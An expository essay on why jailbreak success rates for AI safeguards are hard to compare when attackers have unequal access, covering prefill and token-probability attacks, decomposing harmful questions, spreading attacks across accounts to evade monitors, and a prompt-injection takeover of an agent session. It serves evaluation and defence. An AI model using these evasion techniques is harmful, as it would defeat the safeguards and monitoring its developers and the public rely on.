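Developers also add and remove these features. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended writing the start of Claude's answer for ordinary uses, such as getting structured data without an introduction. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support this, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that connects programs to AI models. An attack that relied on the feature would fail on the newer models even if their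 refusal training were no better.

Access can differ even between two customers using the same model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on Claude Fable 5.1 and some other models, new accounts can't edit the messages or system prompt around Claude's recorded reasoning mid-conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2, the restriction covers every account. Anthropic introduced the restriction to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning, but as a side effect, a tester with an old account could run attacks on Fable 5.1 that a tester with a new account could not.

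The usual labels for attacks don't capture all of these differences. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full access to the model and "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a white-box attacker can change any part of the model and train it further, whereas Xu and colleagues let white-box attackers inspect the weights but not retrain the model. Two white-box success rates may therefore come from attackers with quite different access.

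### What unequal tests can show

The best possible attack never gets weaker as access increases, because an attacker can ignore access they don't need. Someone who has a model's weights can still type prompts into it, so every attack that works with outputs alone also works with the weights. Luo and Han make this point about their own tests, in which attackers saw only the model's text.

Let S_A(out) be the success rate of the best possible attack on defence A by someone who sees only its outputs, and S_A(full) the rate for someone with full access. Then S_A(out) ≤ S_A(full), and the same holds for defence B. Suppose that the best attack on A succeeds 20% of the time with full access, and the best attack on B succeeds 40% of the time with outputs only. Putting these together gives

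S_A(out) ≤ S_A(full) = 20% < 40% = S_B(out) ≤ S_B(full)

With access to outputs only, A's attack success rate is at most 20% and B's is 40%. With full access, A's is 20% and B's is at least 40%. So A is stronger by at least 20 points at both levels of access, although nobody compared the two defences at the same level.

If A's rate with full access is 90% instead, the comparison settles nothing. A's rate with outputs only could be anything from 0% to 90%, and B's rate with full access anything from 40% to 100%. All four of these cases fit the known figures:

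| A, outputs only | A, full access | B, outputs only | B, full access | Stronger with outputs only | Stronger with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 40% | 95% | A | A |
| 10% | 90% | 40% | 60% | A | B |
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 95% | B | A |
| 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | B | B |

This reasoning works only if A's attackers have everything B's attackers have, including at least as many tries. Commercial services often don't meet this condition. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o provided token probabilities. Claude did not, but it let customers write the opening of an answer. An attacker with one of these features can't imitate an attacker with the other, so we can't say which attacker had more access.

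### Why a low measured rate proves less

Testers have only measured the success rates of the attacks they tried, which are lower bounds on the success of the best possible attack. Apart from judging errors and chance, B's 40% is strong evidence of weakness, because better attacks or more access could only raise it. A's 20% is much less certain evidence of strength. If the testers missed an attack that succeeds 60% of the time with full access, the argument that A is stronger fails.

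Testing a defence with full access to the model can underestimate what an attacker with less access could do. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) compares a new attack on Llama 2 7B with earlier ones. An earlier attack calculated from the model's weights succeeded on 54% of requests. Another, which used a language model to reword the requests, succeeded on 92% without using the weights, although it needed ten restarts. The new attack used only token probabilities and succeeded on 100%.

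The researchers' own intermediate results varied just as much, even though their access stayed the same. Their basic prompt never worked on this model, adding an automated search raised the success rate to about half, and an improved search raised it to 100%. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered attacks calculated from weights unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on the text.

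Testers can make the comparison more reliable by also running every attack that worked on B against A. If those attacks also succeed less often on A, then A is at least stronger against that set. This rules out the possibility that A looks strong only because its testers missed an attack that B's testers found, but it doesn't show how often a better attack with full access might succeed on A.

### Different routes to the same score

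Andriushchenko and colleagues reported success on all 50 of their harmful requests for each of the leading models they tested, but they used different kinds of access for different models. They used token probabilities to attack open models and GPT-4o. For Claude models, they controlled the system prompt and the opening of the answer. Previously published success rates on the same Claude models ranged from 16% to 68%, although those studies used other requests and sometimes other judges.

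GPT-4 judged the answers, and about 20% of the successes it counted on Claude 2.1 were false positives, so "near-total" is a better description than 100%. These scores can't rank the models, which are all obsolete now. The Claude scores also measured an interface that Anthropic has since changed. OpenAI made a similar change before the study appeared, when it altered a setting that influenced the token probabilities its service reported. Two earlier attacks had relied on that setting and stopped working after the change.

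Removing features that give attackers information has limits as a defence. The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers using only whether each query was blocked.

### Knowing the design

Attackers may also know more about one defence than another. An open defence usually has a published paper and code, while a company can keep its filter's design secret.

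Attacks on MELON, the defence that runs an agent twice, succeeded more often when the attacker had information about its design. Without that information, the search program that Nasr and colleagues used happened to find some injections that took effect only in the run with the user's real request. When the program was given the information, it could look for such injections deliberately, and its success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

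That is a large gain for the attacker, but even with secrecy, MELON failed in three cases out of four. The result comes from one defence around one model, so it can't serve as a general correction for secrecy. Disclosure might make a filter with a simple hidden rule fail completely but have no effect on one with no exploitable rule.

Anyone comparing a secret design with a published one should therefore report what the attackers knew. The inference from unequal access also applies to unequal knowledge, because attackers can ignore a description they don't need. If the best attack on the published defence succeeds less often than the best attack on the secret one, the published defence is stronger, and publishing the secret design can't reverse that. If the best attack on the secret defence succeeds less often, that defence's advantage may last only until its design leaks.

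### Open weights

The UK AI Security Institute found that its experts could jailbreak open-weight models much faster than well-defended commercial ones. A written summary of Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, but Davies didn't give that figure in the talk. The institute compared different models, so part of the gap may come from how much each developer had invested in defences. The experts broke some poorly defended commercial models about as quickly as the open-weight ones.

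Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals and filters as well as inspect its weights. A test that only lets them inspect the weights therefore overstates how much protection the model provides in that setting. But such a test may be right for a filter on a company's server. If the filter is an open classifier, attackers can download a copy and practise on it, but they can't switch off the one on the server.

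Defences that survive full access would have to rely on something attackers can't remove. The institute describes early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of a model's training data can stop it from learning a dangerous skill while preserving harmless ones, though it isn't yet clear how precisely developers can do this. A model trained this way would have little to reveal even without refusals, so a low attack success rate would reflect missing knowledge.

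Commercial services can offer some of the same opportunities. The institute warns that access to fine-tuning, or to a version without certain safeguards, may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A developer's published success rate may not apply to customers with this access.

### Defences that watch accounts

Most tests send each harmful request separately and record whether the model answers, so they can't measure a defence that responds to what a user has done over days or weeks. Anthropic describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as one layer alongside safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact. A test of single prompts covers the classifiers and safety training but largely misses the access controls and monitoring.

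Suppose an attack needs 2,000 tries and a filter blocks 90% of them. If the developer bans an account after 20 blocks, the attacker will use up about 90 accounts. If each new account takes an hour to obtain, the bans add 90 hours to the attack. A tester whose account is exempt from bans would miss this delay and give the same score to a developer that bans nobody.

Monitoring also matters when no single request looks harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-defended models usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the most successful ordinary jailbreak. When the attackers divided each question into harmless-looking parts and used a weaker model to combine the answers, they got 50.6% right, although the weaker model alone did little better than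 guessing.

Llama Guard 3, which read one prompt at a time, recognised these parts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Another monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and judged them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a retrained Llama Guard. Attackers could still cause many more false alarms by mixing in harmless questions, and the monitor works only if the developer can trace all the prompts to one user.

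Attackers can avoid that by spreading a task over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor reading one conversation at a time caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as attacks contained in a single conversation. The paper's alternative groups similar activity from different accounts and has a language model review suspicious groups. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the single-conversation monitor at the same rate. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic increased.

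Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of this system for two months. The system caught repeated jailbreak attempts because the attackers reused variants of the same prompts after switching accounts. A benchmark that treats every prompt as a new conversation would not count these detections in the system's score.

Attackers can adapt to monitoring as well. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested two automated attacks against a filter that judges groups of similar queries. One attack succeeded 77% of the time against a filter that judged each query separately, but 0% of the time against the group filter. The other attack's success rate fell from 80% to 9%. After the researchers adapted the attacks to the group filter, the attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. A test that leaves out such a filter misses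 the protection it gives against unmodified attacks, but including it without adaptive attacks would make it look far stronger than it is.

An ordinary test could account for bans as Clymer and colleagues propose, by adding to each tester's score the time they would have lost to a ban. The developer needs to measure that time only once for each set of identity checks, and experts may have to estimate the effect of illegal tactics that testers can't use. In a comparison, the same procedure could produce two figures for each developer: the time needed to get past the filters and the extra time caused by bans.

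### Ways to make the comparison fairer

The simplest remedy is to test every defence at the lowest level of access they all share, usually outputs only. This still allows most of the 34 published attacks that Xu and colleagues list. Of these, 25 require only sending prompts and reading the results, three also use a stand-in model, and six need the target's weights.

Testing every defence at the lowest shared level of access allows a direct ranking for attackers with that access, and any attack that succeeds would also work for attackers with more. But these tests can make an open classifier look safer than it is, because a real attacker could download the weights and practise on them. A company choosing between an open classifier and a commercial one should therefore also test each with the access real attackers would have to it. This measures the company's exposure, though it can't show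 which classifier is better designed.

A grid of results by access level preserves more information. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) does this with one attack that uses only outputs, one that uses token probabilities and one that uses weights. With only one attack at each level, however, a difference between levels may come from the quality of the attacks.

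The rule that extra access never hurts the attacker helps to correct such a grid. Suppose testers obtain these results for an open defence, A, and a commercial one, B:

| Defence | Outputs only | Token probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, measured | 35% | 50% | 20% |
| A, corrected | at least 35% | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| B, measured | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| B, corrected | at least 40% | at least 40% | at least 40% |

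Attackers with A's weights could do better than 20%, since they could ignore the weights and use the attack that succeeded 50% of the time. The testers should therefore replace the 20% with 50%. In the corrected grid, the two defences have similar results when attackers see only outputs, and there is no basis for ranking them at the other levels. Without the correction, the 20% would have made A look stronger than B at every level. Outsiders usually can't fill B's empty cells unless its developer gives them more access.

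Another remedy is to build attacks on an open stand-in model and send them unchanged to every defence, which requires no special access to the targets. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks built on the open model Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and considerably more often against several open models from other families. The study lists possible explanations for the difference, including filters around the commercial service, model size and differences in safety training.

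The choice of stand-in may also make attacks work better on some targets than on others. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over to a target if it works well on the stand-in and if the two models process text in similar ways. To test the effect of similarity, the researchers trained a stand-in on a target's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks built on the retrained stand-in worked better against the target, even though the target's defences hadn't changed.

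Xu and colleagues propose dividing an attack's success rate on the target by its success rate on the stand-in. If an attack works 80% of the time on the stand-in, 60% on defence A and 20% on defence B, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.25. This adjusts for the strength of the attack but not for how similar each target is to the stand-in, so A's ratio could be higher because A is the weaker defence or because it is more like the stand-in. Testers could reduce this bias by using stand-ins from several model families and checking whether the ranking stays the same. Even then, a low success rate would show only that attacks developed on the stand-ins fail against the target, and an attacker who can query the target directly doesn't have to rely on those attacks.

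## What if developers and outside testers have different access?

A developer that tests its own defence has far more access than an outsider. It can read the classifier's scores, practise on a version of the model without safeguards, and continue after hundreds of blocked requests without having its account closed. It usually has to test a rival's product through the same service as any customer. The attack success rates it measures for the two products can then differ even if the defences are equally strong.

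Better access makes the developer's own defence look weaker, because its testers find attacks they would have missed from outside. Tuning has the opposite effect. A developer can retrain its filter on whatever its test turns up, run the test again and publish the lower rate, while the rival has never seen the test. Suppose poorer access lowers the rival's measured rate by a points, and tuning lowers the developer's own rate by t points without making its defence any stronger against new attacks. Then

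measured gap = true gap + a − t

where each gap is the developer's own rate minus the rival's. If both defences would fail 30% of the time against new attacks by testers with full access, the true gap is zero. With a = 10 and t = 15, the developer reports 15% for itself and 20% for the rival, and appears to be ahead. With t = 5 it reports 25% and 20%, and appears to be behind. Nobody can assume that the two errors cancel out, and the published rates don't show which is larger.

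### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The results are therefore much better evidence about the models' trained behaviour than about the protected products that customers used.

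OpenAI's main jailbreak test had 60 questions on subjects that the company's policies prohibit. Each question appeared in about 20 variations, such as a translation or a version with distracting instructions, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts. An automated grader scored how bad each answer was. The main measure, Goodness@0.1, averages one minus that score over the worst tenth of attempts, or about 120 answers.

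The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and all four did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But after reading many of the answers, OpenAI's testers attributed most of the gap between Claude and the two leading OpenAI models to grading errors. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked tactful redirections as failures, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. For example, when a landlord wanted a professional way to hide discrimination against tenants, the grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which explained the lawful selection criteria.

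Such errors lower the score more when it averages only the worst tenth of answers. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely, but the grader marks 3% of the answers, or 36, as completely harmful. All 36 could fall among the worst 120, which would lower the score from 1 to 0.7. An average over all the answers would drop only to 0.97.

In a second test, the model had to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, while the prompts tried to get it to reveal the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning and o3 did best, and Sonnet 4 beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. Appeals to outside authority often worked on o3 but not on Sonnet 4, while Sonnet 4 tended to accept claims that the rules had changed, which o3 resisted, so a different mix of prompts could have changed their order.

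OpenAI tried to equalise the settings in this test by leaving out the developer message, a separate channel its GPT models accept for instructions from whoever builds an application. The Claude models had no equivalent. When the testers put the developer message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. Leaving it out made the comparison of models fairer, but it also removed a defence that OpenAI's customers could use.

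OpenAI's familiarity with its own models put them at a disadvantage in a third test, which measured whether users could get a model to break its standing instructions. Human red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI reused them unchanged on the other models. Both Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected. Claude may have had weaknesses that these prompts didn't test.

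Anthropic's half of the exercise used different tests, many of them long simulated conversations. VentureBeat reported that o3 came out better aligned than Opus 4, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were willing to cooperate with misuse, including requests about drugs and bioweapons. So o4-mini looked robust in OpenAI's jailbreak test but worrying in Anthropic's misuse tests. Both findings may be right, because the tests used different requests and forms of conversation. Anthropic also left out a stronger OpenAI model, o3-pro, because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's testing software supported best.

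Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. OpenAI said that differences in access and its deep familiarity with its own models made a fair, exact comparison difficult. Anthropic said it wanted to find the most worrying actions a model might attempt, not measure how likely they were in ordinary use. The exercise does support one broad comparison, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than the four reasoning models. That gap remained after OpenAI checked the grader, while the small gap between Claude and o3 mostly disappeared.

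### What the government institutes received

Government testers had much deeper access than either company had to its rival. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described the companies' work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table draws on both accounts.

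| | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased defences | Prototypes of its safeguards | Several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers |
| Unguarded models | Variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from no protection to full protection |
| View inside the filter | The written reasoning of its safety monitors | Classifier scores in real time |
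| Documents | Design details and internal policy on biological misuse | Design details, known weaknesses, prohibited requests and marking criteria |
| Account bans | Switched off | Not stated |
| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact at critical times |

This access let Anthropic's testers develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger versions of the defence. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned flaws in the product's setup that let harmful material pass in or out without reaching the moderation system. Testers who can only send prompts to a model could easily miss such flaws.

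Testing time also mattered when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. A shorter test might have recorded the flaws as harmless, but further work showed that an attacker could combine them with a prompt injection to take control of the computer session. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

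Ranking these results in a league table would be misleading. OpenAI points out that real attackers can't read its monitors' reasoning or switch off its bans. Towards the end of the collaboration, the UK institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Those flags would probably have got an ordinary user banned. A developer that gave testers only its public service might have looked stronger because the testers had less access.

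Repeated rounds also gave the developers a chance to tune their defences. OpenAI strengthened its monitors using a set of universal jailbreaks that the UK institute had found, and measured the improvement on the same set. That is a sensible way to repair the monitors, but a low success rate on those jailbreaks is weak evidence that they would stop new ones. Anthropic responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness. A new test by people who hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds would be the best way to tell how much either repair achieved.

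The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems, but its trends report says that it doesn't aim to benchmark or compare specific models or developers. Its finding that one system took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another is therefore evidence of a trend, not a judgement of two companies. The Institute may also be cautious about comparisons because its agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company that expected a public ranking would have reason to offer less access.

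### Equal access through the public interface

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every company's model through its developer's API and scoring the text that came back. They didn't need any company to provide an unguarded model or classifier scores, so a company couldn't improve its position by sharing less.

Equal access makes the testing less thorough. FAR.AI's fixed attacks didn't use the models as agents, so the test didn't cover flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent. A filter could also have a serious weakness that testers would find quickly if they could see its scores, but would rarely find by random search. The leaderboard therefore compares the models under the access that outsiders have, not under the kind of testing that the institutes did in 2025.

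A developer may run different filters on its API and in its chat application, so testing one doesn't show how well the other is protected. FAR.AI's choice to test the API is right for a company that plans to build on it, but a regulator worried about members of the public would want the chat application tested as well.

### Whose rules decide what counts as harmful

Developers also have different policies on what their models may say, so a tester who applies one company's policy to another's model will record some permitted answers as failures. OpenAI chose its 60 jailbreak questions to cover areas it prohibits. The UK institute used OpenAI's definition of misuse when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, and Anthropic gave the institutes its own list of prohibited requests. A low attack success rate in each case would show that the company enforced its own rules, but a company with narrower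 rules would have less to enforce.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much the decision to count an answer as a successful jailbreak can depend on policy. The original request asked for the most effective tactics for promoting racism, and the jailbreak put it in the past tense. Both Claude models answered with a list that included segregation, discriminatory laws and propaganda, and explained that knowing this history helps people to counter racism. OpenAI counted the answers as failures, but a history teacher might consider them acceptable. In another past-tense example, o4-mini gave detailed advice on faking a restaurant's hygiene records. That answer is much harder to defend, but it also counts as one failure.

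Timm and colleagues tried to choose requests that any developer would forbid, and they rewrote technical ones that someone might ask for innocent reasons. Their outside reviewers still disagreed about some requests in chemistry and explosives, where industrial and educational uses overlap with dangerous ones. The team also asked each target model whether the requests were harmful, and every model classified almost all the requests in these two domains as harmful. Disagreement over policy is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps on the leaderboard.

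This approach works for weapons because the companies largely agree on what to prohibit. They may not agree on hate speech, political persuasion or copyrighted text, so a shared test on those topics would need to rank the defences only on requests that every tested developer prohibits, and give a separate score for each developer's own rules.

### Outside assessors in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both letting outsiders work on their premises. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

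OpenAI's arrangement is the more limited of the two. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of assessors. Two of the four assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their part of the work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

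| Assessor and company | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to an employee's | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, under agreed limits | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team on site for six weeks | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

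The rules on publication differ too. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and the limits of what it could see. This helps readers compare results, because they can't interpret a success rate without knowing what access the testers had.

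OpenAI lists safeguards among the subjects of its programme, along with alignment and monitoring, but Apollo Research and Transluce describe work on how the model itself behaves. That work may reveal a model that deceives its developers, but it won't measure how often users get harmful help despite a filter. METR is the only assessor in both companies' programmes, so it would be a natural candidate to run the same safeguard test at both. It would first need the same access and publication rights at each.

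The case for embedding assessors is also stronger for some risks than for others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. That is a good argument about misaligned models, but jailbreakers attack the finished product, and testers can learn much of what they need by doing the same. Inside access would help them most in testing account monitoring and bans, which depend on how the company responds after an alarm.

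Access alone won't make results comparable. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. This freedom helps them find problems that the developer hadn't thought of, but nobody can rank the figures from two teams that used different methods at two companies. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

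### Ways to even out the access

The most direct remedy is for several developers to agree to give one tester the same access for the same length of time. This would include a fixed version of the product, an unguarded model, a view of the filter's decisions and accounts exempt from bans. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that rivals will accept a common procedure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an assessment covering the same four weeks. The assessment studied the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies and didn't measure jailbreaks, but a safeguard test could follow the same pattern.

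Even under identical access terms, testers would get different information from different developers. OpenAI showed the UK institute its monitors' written reasoning, while Anthropic showed its testers numerical scores. Either could be more useful to an attacker, depending on the filter. Testers could address this by testing each product twice, first through the public service and then with everything the developer can provide. The public test has to come first because testers can't forget what the developer shows them. Its results could be used to rank the products against ordinary attackers, and the increase in attack success in the second test would give a rough idea of how much each defence relies on secrecy.

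Developers could instead submit their defences to a neutral host, which would run every filter around the same model, set them all to the same false-alarm rate and have the same team attack them. If the host kept its test requests secret, nobody could tune a filter to them. This approach would work best for separate classifiers. It wouldn't work for refusal training or Anthropic's activation probe, because both are tied to a particular model. The host would also have to store several companies' filters securely, since a leak would let attackers practise on them in private.

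Using a shared reference defence would take fewer resources. Each company's red team would attack its own product and also the same open model, protected by the same open filter. Suppose team A succeeds on 40% of requests against the reference and 10% against its own company's product, while team B succeeds on 80% and 20%. From the product results alone, A's product looks twice as strong. The reference results show that team B either attacks better or has a more lenient judge, and the teams could find out which by scoring each other's transcripts. But these results can't be used to correct the ranking, because each team knows its own product far better than the reference, and this advantage may be larger for one team than the other. The reference is most useful as a warning that two published figures came from unequal tests.

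None of these arrangements would help the public if companies could withhold unflattering results. Before the test, the parties should agree which figures will be published, when, and what a company may remove. The published result should include at least the success rate, the number of tries, the access given and the version tested. METR stated in its report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. FAR.AI's approach is also workable. It sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct factual errors, left operational details out of the public version, and offers the full report to governments and established researchers on request. All results should come out on the same date, because a company that could delay its result would also have time to repair its product, and readers would then be comparing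 an old version of one defence with a new version of another.

Companies have reasons to refuse some of this. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Deep access also takes engineering work, such as the special configurations OpenAI had to build for the UK institute. Rivalry is another obstacle. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that shortly after the 2025 exercise, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the exercise, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

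The security argument is strong for working jailbreaks and details of a filter's design. It is weaker for success rates, though attackers can use a public ranking to choose which model to try first. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that people blocked by one model could try others, but they expect publicity to push developers to improve. Attackers could also find the weakest models themselves, since most of FAR.AI's techniques came from public sources. The commercial argument is a good reason to keep a competitor's engineers away from a filter's internals, but not to exclude an assessor that has no stake in either company and has agreed to keep the design confidential.
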